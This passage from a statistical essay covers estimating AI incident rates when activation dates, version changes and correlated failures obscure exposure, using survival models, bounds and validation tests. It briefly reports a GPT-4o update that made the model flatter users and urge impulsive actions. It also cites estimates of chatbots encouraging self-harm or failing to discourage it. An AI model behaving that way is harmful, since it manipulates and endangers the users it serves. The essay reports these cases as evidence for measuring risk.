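In Sondhi's simulations, the usual correction for late entry gave unbiased comparisons between treatments once the model included the right characteristics. Without reweighting, estimates for the whole population became biased when those characteristics strongly affected survival and truncation was heavy. The simulated analyst knew every observed patient's entry time, but an outsider doesn't know when silent licences were activated. The outsider would have to fit the full likelihood to each group separately, and the cautious group has only seven failures. Even if every activation date were known, seven failures would give a 95% interval of about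 0.002 to 0.010 a month.

Another approach is to weight each observed unit by the inverse of its chance of being observed. Wang, Ying and Xu (2022), in *Doubly Robust Estimation under Covariate-Induced Dependent Left Truncation*, warn that this weighting is sensitive to errors in the model of the truncation time. Their alternative combines that model with a model of the event time and is doubly robust, meaning that it remains valid if either model is correct.

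These methods adjust only for recorded characteristics. A sales list shows whether a buyer is a hospital or a retailer, but it is unlikely to show how carefully the buyer supervises its software.

### Modelling the correlation directly

When no useful characteristics are available, an analyst can model the dependence directly. Ye and Ng assumed that the logarithms of X and T follow a joint normal distribution, and estimated their covariance along with the other parameters. Stochastic EM needs little change, because it can draw each silent unit's two times from the joint distribution.

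They tested this on 5,000 simulated batches of 200 units for each setting. Both logarithms had a variance of 1, so their covariance equals their correlation.

| True covariance | Median time to failure | Warranty | Cut-off | Average bias | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 4 | 6 | −0.03 | 0.15 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3 | 4 | −0.18 | 0.31 |
| 0.4 | 3.7 | 3 | 4 | −0.06 | 0.32 |

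In the longer window, the average estimate was close to the true covariance, but the typical error in one batch was half the size of that covariance. In the shorter window, the average estimate was about 0.12 when the true covariance was 0.3, so an analyst would tend to conclude that the dependence was weak. The third setting also had a short window, but its bias was smaller. Its typical error was just as large, though, and an estimate from one batch could easily have shown no dependence.

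Relative to typical failure times, even the shorter window was longer than the one in the AI example. The simulation's cut-off was 4 time units, and the median time to failure was 2.7 or 3.7. In the example of 1,000 identical licences, the cut-off is 12 months, and half of the deployments would have an incident within 35 months of activation.

The method also relies on the assumed form of the relationship between activation and risk. A joint lognormal distribution makes systems activated later consistently safer or consistently riskier, so it cannot represent a seasonal pattern. Outside the window, the model extrapolates the relationship fitted to the failures.

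Ye and Ng fitted the dependent model to one real data set, the car components under warranty. Akaike's criterion was 1,166.2 for the dependent model and 1,165.0 for the best independent one, a difference too small to choose between them. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of dependence, because the dependent model has lognormal lifetimes and the independent one has Weibull lifetimes. Fitting the joint lognormal model with and without its covariance would isolate it, but Ye and Ng's published comparison doesn't include the version without covariance.

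## When deployments share one model and change together

The likelihood also assumes that licences fail independently and that all of them follow the same two distributions throughout the study. This is reasonable for furnace parts because, although parts from one batch may share a defect, the company cannot alter them once they are in people's homes. A vendor that hosts its own model, however, can change every customer's copy overnight.

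### One cause, many failures

In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The company changed the model's instructions late on Sunday and started a full rollback on Monday that took about 24 hours. Long-standing users and people who had joined that week therefore encountered the same fault over the same few days. Results from automated evaluations and a small user trial had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

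Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints in 2026 about its coding agent to three separate changes.

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Sessions affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April | those on the default setting |
| bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | those left idle for over an hour |
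| instruction to keep answers short | 16 April | 20 April | those using any of three models |

Together they looked like a broad but inconsistent decline, and Anthropic at first had trouble distinguishing the complaints from normal variation in feedback. Customers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected, so grouping deployments by model name would have mixed affected and unaffected ones. Whether a forgetful answer counts as an incident depends on the definition chosen at the start, but a more dangerous fault could spread in the same way.

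A newly published weakness has a similar effect without any action by the vendor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a single vulnerability in a widely used model can cause failures in several sectors at once. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) states that one adversarial prompt could trigger every agent built on the same model. Repairs can also cause failures. Forlini (2026) reported in *'A failure of implementation'* that IT teams were rushing to patch security flaws that AI had uncovered, and that some patches caused system failures.

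An incident at one site can also reduce exposure at others. Suppose a serious incident in month 6 of the 1,000-licence example leads every buyer to stop activating licences and switch off any already in use for three months. Ignoring the few licences that have failed, the year's exposure is about 3,070 deployment-months. An analyst who assumed steady activation and uninterrupted use would count about 5,010, and would underestimate the incident rate by almost 40%.

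### What a thousand copies are worth

Medical researchers face the same problem when they study patients in groups, such as those of one clinic. Hemming, Girling and colleagues (2011), in *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials*, give the standard correction. Grouping multiplies the variance of an average by

1 + (n − 1)ρ

where n is the number of units in each group and ρ is the intra-cluster correlation, which measures how strongly units in the same group resemble each other. This factor is known as the design effect.

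For 1,000 deployments of one model and a correlation ρ of only 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.01, or about 11. The deployments then carry as much information as 1,000/11, or about 91, independent ones. Adding more deployments hardly helps, because even with a million of them the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 100 here.

In the example, the vendor expects 92 failures in the first year. If licences were independent, the count would fall between about 74 and 110 in 95% of years. With a correlation of 0.01, the range is roughly 33 to 151.

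A correlation of 0.01 sounds negligible, but for rare events it implies large swings in the shared risk. If p is the average probability of failing within a year, and this probability varies from year to year with standard deviation σ, then

ρ = σ² / (p(1 − p))

With p at 9.2%, a correlation of 0.01 means σ is about 2.9 percentage points, so a typical year's risk might be 6% or 12%. One bad update could easily change the risk by that much. If p were 1%, the same correlation would require σ to be about as large as p.

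Analysts should therefore be cautious about borrowing a value of ρ from another field. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives a typical range of 0.01 to 0.10 for training delivered at clinical sites or through teaching programmes, but no comparable range appears to exist for AI deployments. It is safer to estimate how much the shared risk could plausibly vary between years and calculate ρ from that.

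The ordinary interval is adequate for estimating the failure rate under the versions that actually ran, if failures were otherwise independent. Predicting failures in other years or under other versions requires the wider interval, as when an insurer prices next year's cover. But a single batch on a single model gives only one draw of the shared risk, so an analyst cannot tell from its annual total how large ρ is.

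Data on k unrelated models would raise the maximum effective number from 1/ρ to k/ρ. However, different models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that this is more common among models from the same company and among larger models. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) finds that, in simulated financial markets, two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weaker models from the same company. Models from five vendors may therefore count as fewer than five independent models. Neither paper measured incident rates in real deployments, so we can't calculate how many fewer from their results.

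### How an update looks on the wrong clock

The time to incident, T, runs from activation, but an update arrives on a calendar date. Suppose 1,000 licences have the same activation rate as before, 0.1 a month, but the incident rate, instead of staying constant at 0.02 a month, rises from 0.01 to 0.03 when a new version arrives in month 6. The new version reaches a licence activated in month 1 after five months of use and one activated in month 5 after one month.

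Age has no effect on the failure rate here, but an analyst who knew every activation date and looked only at time in use would see the rate rise steadily, from about 0.017 a month at activation to 0.021 after three months and 0.030 after six. This happens because every deployment with six months of use has reached the new version, while many of the records of first days in use come from the old one. A licence activated in month 12 would have a rate of 0.030 from its first day. The analyst might wrongly conclude that risk grows with age and advise the vendor to watch its oldest customers.

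Dividing the same data at the release date gives the right answer:

| Version | Deployment-months | First incidents | Rate a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| old, months 0 to 6 | 1,457 | 15 | 0.010 |
| new, months 6 to 12 | 3,165 | 95 | 0.030 |
| both together | 4,622 | 110 | 0.024 |

A short fault is even harder to see when failures are plotted by time since activation. The failures from GPT-4o's few bad days would be spread over every length of use, whereas plotting them by calendar date would show a sharp spike.

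### Age, calendar date and activation date

Adding the calendar date to the model creates a different problem. Suppose a product's overall incident rate is falling. Users may be learning to avoid its mistakes, the vendor may be releasing better versions, or the latest buyers may be safer than the first. Demographers call these age, period and cohort effects. *An Assessment and Extension of the Mechanism-Based Approach* defines them as changes with a person's age, changes with calendar time, and differences between generations that neither age nor calendar time explains. For licences, age is the time since activation, and a generation is a group of buyers who started at the same time.

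The three cannot vary freely, because

calendar date = activation date + age

In this invented example, the analyst knows every activation date. The table gives incidents per 1,000 deployment-months.

| Activated | First quarter of use | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 40 | 32 | 26 |
| April to June | 32 | 26 | 20 |
| July to September | 26 | 20 | 16 |

Learning alone cannot explain these figures, since later buyers start at a lower rate. Safer late adopters alone cannot explain them either, since each group improves with use. But at least three other explanations fit perfectly:

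| Change per quarter of use | Change per calendar quarter | Change per later group of buyers | Rate if buyers like the first group started in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | −20% | none | 20 |
| −20% | none | −20% | 40 |
| −36% | +25% | −36% | 78 |

In the top row, the model improves and nothing else changes. In the middle row, the model stays the same, but users learn and later buyers are safer. In the bottom row, the model gets worse, but users learn faster and later buyers are even safer, which hides the decline. More data of this kind would not help distinguish the three explanations, although their predictions for a careless new buyer differ almost fourfold.

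*Some simulations of age-period-cohort analysis applying Bayesian regularization* gives the general rule that, when the logarithm of the rate has linear slopes for age, period and cohort, an analyst can add any number to both the age and cohort slopes and subtract it from the period slope without changing the fit.

Adding an assumption produces a single answer, but that answer depends on the assumption. *Time-to-event estimation of birth prevalence trends* describes a dispute over autism diagnoses, in which a critic pointed out that the chosen constraint could just as easily have led to the opposite conclusion. Leaving out a variable is also a constraint, because it sets that variable's effect to zero. A survival model that uses only time since activation therefore sets the effects of calendar date and activation date to zero.

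The problem affects only straight-line trends. *Constraints in Random Effects Age-Period-Cohort Models* (2019) explains that analysts can estimate curves and other departures from a straight line without imposing a constraint. If a jump hits all groups of buyers on the same date, analysts can therefore identify it as a calendar effect, but they can't do this for a slow improvement over many updates.

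These effects are easily confused in AI usage data. Anthropic (2026) compared users who had signed up for its chatbot at least six months earlier with newer ones. The longer-standing users' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, as judged by the company's own model. The gap was about 3 points within the same kind of task and 4 points after further adjustments for the model, the type of use and the country. But all the conversations came from one week in February 2026. On a single date, a user's sign-up date determines the time since sign-up, so the data cannot separate a learning effect, even a nonlinear one, from a difference between early and late adopters. The data also excluded users who had stopped using the chatbot. Anthropic acknowledges both problems and expects later data to separate the effects better.

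Even the direction of the age effect is uncertain. Experienced users of Claude Code are more likely to let it act without approving each step, which could raise the incident rate. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users who have had 750 sessions work this way in over 40% of sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users, which could lower the rate. The product was also changing daily, and its user base doubled between January and mid-February.

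### Repairs and the dates they need

Analysts have several ways to allow for shared changes, and these differ in how much they require about activation.

| Repair | What the analyst needs to know about activation |
|---|---|
| restart the clock at each version | which licences were in use at the release, and the start dates of later ones |
| let the rate vary by calendar period | how many deployments were in use in each period |
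| count incidents with one cause as one event | nothing, if the rate is per year of the model's operation |
| add a shared random effect | how many deployments were in use in each period |

**Restarting the clock** means measuring T from the release of the current version or from activation, whichever came later. If activation is unseen, the analyst can still write down the likelihood. Let v be the release date, and δ₁ and δ₂ the incident rates before and after it. A licence activated at time x, before the release, stays free of incidents until the cut-off date with probability

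exp(−δ₁(v − x) − δ₂(T0 − v))

This replaces S_T(T0 − x) in the integral for silent licences, but it adds another parameter to a likelihood that was already nearly flat. Also, neither Ghosh nor Ye and Ng tested their methods on a failure rate that changes on a calendar date.

Frequent updates also leave few incidents for each version. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If the 92 failures in the licence example were spread evenly over six versions, each version would have about 15. Even with exposure known, the upper end of the 95% interval for each version's failure rate would then be three times the lower end. Important changes may also happen without a new version number. The faults in Claude Code came from settings, a bug and an instruction, so an analyst would also need a log of such changes.

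It is tempting to carry the old version's record over to the new one. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, studied how far this is justified for safety-critical software, such as the systems that shut down nuclear reactors. Suppose the old version is known to fail on a fraction p of demands, and an assessor is confident to degree c that the new one is no worse. Before any testing of the new version, the assessor can guarantee only that its expected failure probability is at most

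1 − (1 − p)c

If p is 0.001 and confidence is complete, the limit is also 0.001, so the assessor cannot claim any improvement. At 90% confidence, the limit rises to about 0.10, a hundred times higher, because nothing limits how bad the new version could be in the remaining 10% of cases.

Littlewood and colleagues also show that using the old version's reliability distribution as a prior for the new one is too optimistic, even if the new one is certainly better. As an invented example, suppose the old version's failure probability was equally likely to be 0.0001 or 0.1, and the new version's is equally likely to be 0.0001 or 0.001. If the new version handles 1,000 demands without a failure, an assessor using the old distribution would rule out 0.1 and expect a failure probability of 0.0001. The correct expectation is 0.00036, because a version with a failure probability of 0.001 has a 37%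 chance of passing this test.

**Letting the rate vary by calendar period** does not require a list of updates, but the periods must be short enough to separate changes in the rate. Claude Code had two faults at once in early April 2026, none from 10 to 16 April, and another from 16 to 20 April, so a single rate for the month would not describe any of these periods. Differences between periods may also have nothing to do with the model. Lin and colleagues note that California has expanded what driverless-car companies must report, which makes reporting periods hard to compare.

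When activation dates are unknown, a rise in incidents could also mean that more buyers have started using the system. The failed licences can help distinguish this from a bad update, because a bad update affects old and new deployments alike, while a wave of activations mainly adds failures among new ones.

An analyst who knows the update dates can use them directly. *Statistical Analysis of Modern Reliability Data* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes a model in which units age faster under heavier use, and illustrates it with 1,800 office machines, 69 of which failed within 70 weeks. The model could treat an AI system's version the same way as use, so that if an update triples the risk, one month on the new version counts as three on the old. However, the method needs the time in service of every unit, including those that have not failed, and an outside analyst of AI licences does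 not have those times.

**Counting incidents with one cause as one event** avoids treating a thousand copies of one failure as a thousand independent pieces of evidence. The incidents are still distinct, unlike duplicate reports of a single crash. The resulting rate is very uncertain. If the sycophantic update was the only event of its kind in GPT-4o's first year, the estimated rate is one a year, with a 95% interval of about 0.03 to 5.6. The count also gives an update that harms three customers the same weight as one that harms three million, so the analyst has to estimate the size of each event separately. Someone also has to establish the causes, which took Anthropic weeks even with full access to its systems.

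**A shared random effect** multiplies every deployment's incident rate in a given month by the same random factor. The analyst estimates how much this factor varies from how much the monthly counts vary beyond what chance would produce. If incidents are independent and average eight a month, the variance of the monthly counts is also eight. A shared factor with a standard deviation of 30% raises the variance to about 14. But with only twelve months of data, independent incidents would often give a sample variance between 3 and 16, so the analyst could easily miss the shared factor. Selling more licences would raise the monthly counts and make the factor easier to detect, but estimating precisely how much it varies would still take many months.

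## Reporting a range and testing the estimate

A single incident rate is hard to defend when there are so many sources of error. It is better to start with the widest range the data allow and then show how much each further fact or assumption narrows it.

### Bounds that assume nothing about activation

In the example of 1,000 licences, the two shortcuts gave roughly the lowest and highest possible rates. Exposure is at least 386 months, the time the 92 failed licences spent in use, and at most 11,282 months, which assumes that all 908 silent licences have been in use since the day of sale. The rate is therefore between 0.008 and 0.24 incidents per month of use.

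These bounds hold for any distribution of activation delays, and even if early starters are riskier than late ones. They require the number of licences sold and a report of every failure. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) suggests analysing AI incident databases with similar bounds, which the economist Charles Manski developed for selectively missing data.

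The range reflects only the uncertainty from missing exposure data. Random variation adds more, because an observed count of 92 is compatible with an expected count of about 74 to 113. Allowing for both gives a range of 0.007 to 0.29 a month.

The table shows how additional facts narrow the original range, before allowing for chance.

| What the analyst also knows | Possible deployment-months | Rate a month |
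|---|---|---|
| nothing | 386 to 11,282 | 0.008 to 0.24 |
| 607 silent licences are in use at month 12 | 386 to 7,670 | 0.012 to 0.24 |
| silent licences in use have run for 6.9 months on average | 386 to about 6,700 | 0.014 to 0.24 |
| how many licences were active by months 6 and 12 | 2,636 to 6,278 | 0.015 to 0.035 |
| how many were active by the end of each quarter | 3,656 to 5,477 | 0.017 to 0.025 |
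| both the 607 and the 6.9 months | about 4,600 | 0.020 |

A single count of activated licences worked as well as a full list of dates when the delay was exponential. Without that assumption, the count alone doesn't lower the top of the range, because all 607 silent deployments could have started the day before the cut-off. The average time in use alone doesn't lower it either, because very few silent licences might be in use. The count and the average together determine the exposure exactly.

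Quarterly counts are nearly as good, and a vendor could publish them easily. Excluding licences that later failed, 210 were in use by month 3, 375 by month 6, 505 by month 9 and 607 by month 12. The first 210 had each run for nine to twelve months by the cut-off, the next 165 for six to nine, and so on. If nobody stopped using the product, adding up these running times gives the limits in the table. With chance included, the range is 0.014 to 0.031 a month. Its upper end is well below the 0.046 the full likelihood gave without any help from the vendor.

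### When there have been no incidents

If none of the 1,000 licences had produced an incident, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the rate would be zero, but a low but nonzero rate could easily produce no incidents in a year. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand as a seminal discussion of this point.

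If the rate is a constant δ and the exposure is E, the chance of seeing no incidents is exp(−δE). Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper limit:

δ = ln(20) / E ≈ 3 / E

If no failures occur in E deployment-months, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/E, which is known as the rule of three. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is about 3.7/E, so a report should state which one it uses. With an activation rate of 0.1 a month and no failures, the licences would have accumulated 5,012 deployment-months, giving a one-sided limit of 0.0006 a month. An analyst who counted all 12,000 months since sale would get 0.00025, which is falsely reassuring.

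Exposure is harder to estimate when there are no failures, because then there are no activation dates either. The data would look the same if nobody had ever switched the product on, so without outside information the failure rate has no upper limit. With quarterly activation counts, we would know there were at least 3,900 deployment-months, which would put the upper limit at about 0.0008 failures per deployment-month.

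*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends that when a study reports no harm, readers ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it and how many patients they followed for how long. A vendor with no channel for complaints will also have no complaints on record. *Missing data as data* similarly distinguishes people who report that nothing happened from people who stay silent. If 400 buyers confirm that they have used a system for seven months on average without an incident, the limit is 3/2,800, or about 0.0011 a month. That is higher than 0.0006, but it doesn't depend on guesses about the silent buyers.

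*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) is a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy AI systems, and nobody has validated it yet. For failure rates measured per use, Srivastava calculates that 29 trials without a failure put the rate below 10%, 299 put it below 1%, and 2,995 put it below 0.1%, each with 95% confidence. The trials must be independent and resemble real use, and many runs of one model under similar conditions may satisfy neither requirement. *R-BED* also requires assessors to record the remaining risk as an upper limit or explicitly decline to estimate it. They may not record it as zero.

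### A table of assumptions

Bounds are often too wide to act on, so most analysts will also want to report a model's estimate. A sensitivity table shows how much that estimate depends on facts the analyst doesn't have. The table below starts from 1,000 licences, a mean delay of 10 months, full reporting and equal risk for everyone, which give a failure rate of 0.020 a month. It then changes one assumption at a time and shows the rate that would still give an expected total of 92 reported failures under the model.

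| Assumption | Favourable value | Rate a month | Unfavourable value | Rate a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| licences sold | 2,000 | 0.0096 | 500 | 0.044 |
| mean activation delay | 5 months | 0.013 | 20 months | 0.036 |
| share of incidents reported | 100% | 0.020 | 50% | 0.044 |
| risk of late starters compared with early ones | half | 0.011 for late starters | double | 0.034 for late starters |

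In the last row, risk is related to when buyers activate, and late starters are those who activate after month 6. The rate for early starters hardly changes, at 0.022 in one case and 0.017 in the other.

Changing one assumption at a time understates the uncertainty. If the mean delay is 20 months and buyers report only half of all incidents, the rate is 0.086, about twice the rate that either change gives alone. The table should therefore include at least one plausible case in which more than one assumption is unfavorable.

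The failure dates can make some values less plausible. If both distributions are exponential, a mean delay of 5 months has 4% of the likelihood of a 10-month mean, and a 20-month mean has 38%. An analyst who trusts the exponential form could drop the 5-month value. The dates help little with under-reporting.

### Trends, evidence tiers and abstention

Sometimes the evidence is too weak for a rate but good enough for a trend. The framework that Mengesha and colleagues proposed compares harm and exposure between two periods, so that any bias that stays constant cancels out. It grades each estimate by its source:

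- **Tier 1:** direct measurement, such as mandatory crash reports
- **Tier 2:** a combination of partial sources
- **Tier 3:** a plausible range from experts
- **Tier 4:** no estimate, because the plausible range spans more than two orders of magnitude or the experts cannot agree

The result is only as reliable as its weakest input. The analyst gives each estimate an uncertainty factor u, meaning the true value probably lies between the estimate divided by u and the estimate multiplied by u. The framework has no formula for u, so the analyst chooses it by judgement.

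In their chatbot case, Mengesha and colleagues estimated that US users' conversations about suicidal thoughts or self-harm roughly tripled, from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Those in which the chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, or about 1.7 times. Harm per conversation therefore fell by almost half, and they classified the trend as "mitigating", although total harm rose.

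They used uncertainty factors of 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure. Together, these imply that harm per conversation in 2025 was between 0.18 and 1.7 times its 2024 level, so it may have risen. Their simulation gave a weight of 59% to "mitigating", 32% to "unclassifiable" and 10% to "escalating", the category in which both exposure and harm per conversation are growing.

The result depends heavily on tests published by OpenAI. Mengesha and colleagues used them to infer that the share of bad answers was about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year. They estimated harm by multiplying this share by the number of conversations each month, so errors in the number of conversations largely cancel when they divide harm by exposure. The simulation does not account for this cancellation, because it treats errors in harm and exposure as independent. OpenAI had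 tested its own models on challenging conversations, but the calculation applies the results to all chatbots and all relevant conversations. Test results from other companies could therefore do much more to confirm the improvement than better user numbers would.

Mengesha and colleagues declined to give an estimate in other cases. One was AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms. In the best available data, breaches at large firms fell from 117 to 50 while breaches across the whole sector rose by 40%, and the number of attempted attacks was unknown. Another was wrongful arrests based on facial recognition, for which they found a few documented cases a year but no reliable estimate of the true number.

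Their limit of two orders of magnitude is lenient for an incident rate. The range of 0.008 to 0.24 a month would pass, yet an insurer could not set a price with it. A better test is whether the range settles the decision at hand. A range of 0.014 to 0.031 is precise enough for a regulator who would act only above 0.05, but not for one who would act above 0.02. Srivastava adds that the assessor should fix the threshold before seeing the results.

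An analyst should give no rate when neither the number of licences nor the amount of use is known, even roughly. For example, NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, does not adjust the counts in its summary of driverless-car crashes for exposure, because companies don't have to report their mileage or even how many vehicles they run. *The Agent Incident Registry* also gives a whole malware campaign one record, however many victims there were. Without a rate, the analyst can still publish the count and name the missing figure.

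### Three ways to test an estimate

The simplest test is to predict the next period's incidents and compare the prediction with what happens. Ghosh checked the furnace data this way, but correctly predicting the total is weak evidence that the rate is right. The table compares two of the models fitted earlier to the first year of the 1,000-licence example. The second has slower activation and a higher incident rate.

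| Prediction | Incident rate 0.020 | Incident rate 0.045 |
|---|---|---|
| incidents in the next three months | 38 | 42 |
| incidents in the second year | 157 | 181 |
| second-year incidents from licences activated that year | 28 | 58 |
| silent licences in use at month 12 | 67% | 32% |

Three more months of data could not distinguish the models, and even a full year's total would distinguish them only weakly. Splitting the second-year incidents by activation date works much better, because the slower model predicts twice as many incidents from new deployments.

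Prediction intervals can be too narrow even when start dates are known. In *Prediction of Future Failures for Heterogeneous Reliability Field Data*, Lewis-Beck, Tian and Meeker (2020) fitted two models to warranty data on about 63,000 systems from 2011 to 2016, then predicted monthly returns for 2017. For the largest group of products, the 95% intervals contained the true number in only 15 of 24 cases with one model and 19 of 24 with the other, when about 23 would be expected. A forecast for AI licences must also deal with missing start dates, so there is at least as much reason to doubt its intervals.

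**Auditing a random sample** gives a faster answer. The last row of the table shows that the two models predict different numbers of silent licences in use. If the analyst contacts the buyers of 30 random silent licences and finds that 20 are in use, the 95% interval for the share in use is about 49% to 81%. That is compatible with the lower rate but not with the higher one, so 30 enquiries can be more informative than another year of incident totals. The analyst should calculate the share twice, counting the licences of buyers who don't answer first as unused and then as in use. If only 24 buyers reply and 16 of their licences are in use, the share for the whole sample is between 16/30 and 22/30.

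**Hiding known exposure** tests the method. The analyst takes a field with complete records, removes what an outsider would not see, and checks whether the method recovers it. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses a similar design for a different problem. It treats 4,961 AI coding sessions as the whole population, so the true probability of a type of failure not yet seen can be calculated exactly. It then draws 3,000 sessions at random, calculates an upper limit on that probability from them, and repeats this 1,000 times.

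Hard drives would be a convenient place to start. Lewis-Beck and colleagues describe data from the storage company Backblaze, which has recorded the daily status of every drive in its facilities since 2013. A test could work as follows:

1. Take all the drives of one model and treat the day the first one entered service as the sale date for all of them.
2. Choose a cut-off date. Keep the start and failure dates of the drives that had failed by then, and only the number of the others.
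3. Estimate the failure rate and total exposure.
4. Reveal the hidden dates and compare the estimates with the true values.
5. Repeat this for other drive models and cut-off dates, and count how often the 95% interval contains the true rate.

Backblaze also retires working drives. For one model, the number in service fell from over 4,000 to under 500 within 26 weeks. The test would therefore show how badly the method fails when units leave service without being observed, as happens when AI licences are abandoned.

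Driverless cars are a closer match for AI, because one software update can change a whole fleet. Waymo (2025) publishes its mileage and offers data files for outside researchers. Total mileage is enough to check an estimate of exposure, but the full test also requires the date each car entered service and the date of its first crash. An operator could supply these dates without identifying individual vehicles.

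In the nearest existing test, Abraham and colleagues compared press reports of driverless-car incidents with California's mandatory collision records. The records showed five abrupt changes in incidents, and the press reports matched only two of them. The comparison tested press data rather than the survival methods, but those methods would need to work with similar data for most AI products. Even if the methods succeeded with cars or hard drives, that would not show how long offices take to start using the software they buy.

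### Questions to ask about a published rate

1. **What are the unit, the incident and the clock?** A rate per hospital and a rate per scan cannot be compared directly.
2. **Where does the exposure come from?** If it starts at the date of sale, the rate is probably too low. If it covers only failed systems, the rate is far too high.
3. **How many licences are unused, and who checked?** The best evidence is a random sample.
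4. **What share of incidents gets reported, and how quickly?** A fall in the latest months may only reflect late reports.
5. **What does the interval include?** Many intervals cover chance but leave out uncertainty about activation, reporting and the number of licences.
6. **Which versions of the model does it cover?** An update may have made the old rate irrelevant.
7. **If there were no incidents, what is the upper limit?** It should rest on confirmed use, not on silence.
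8. **Has the estimate passed a test that it could have failed?** A forecast made in advance or an independent audit counts, but a good fit to the original data does not.
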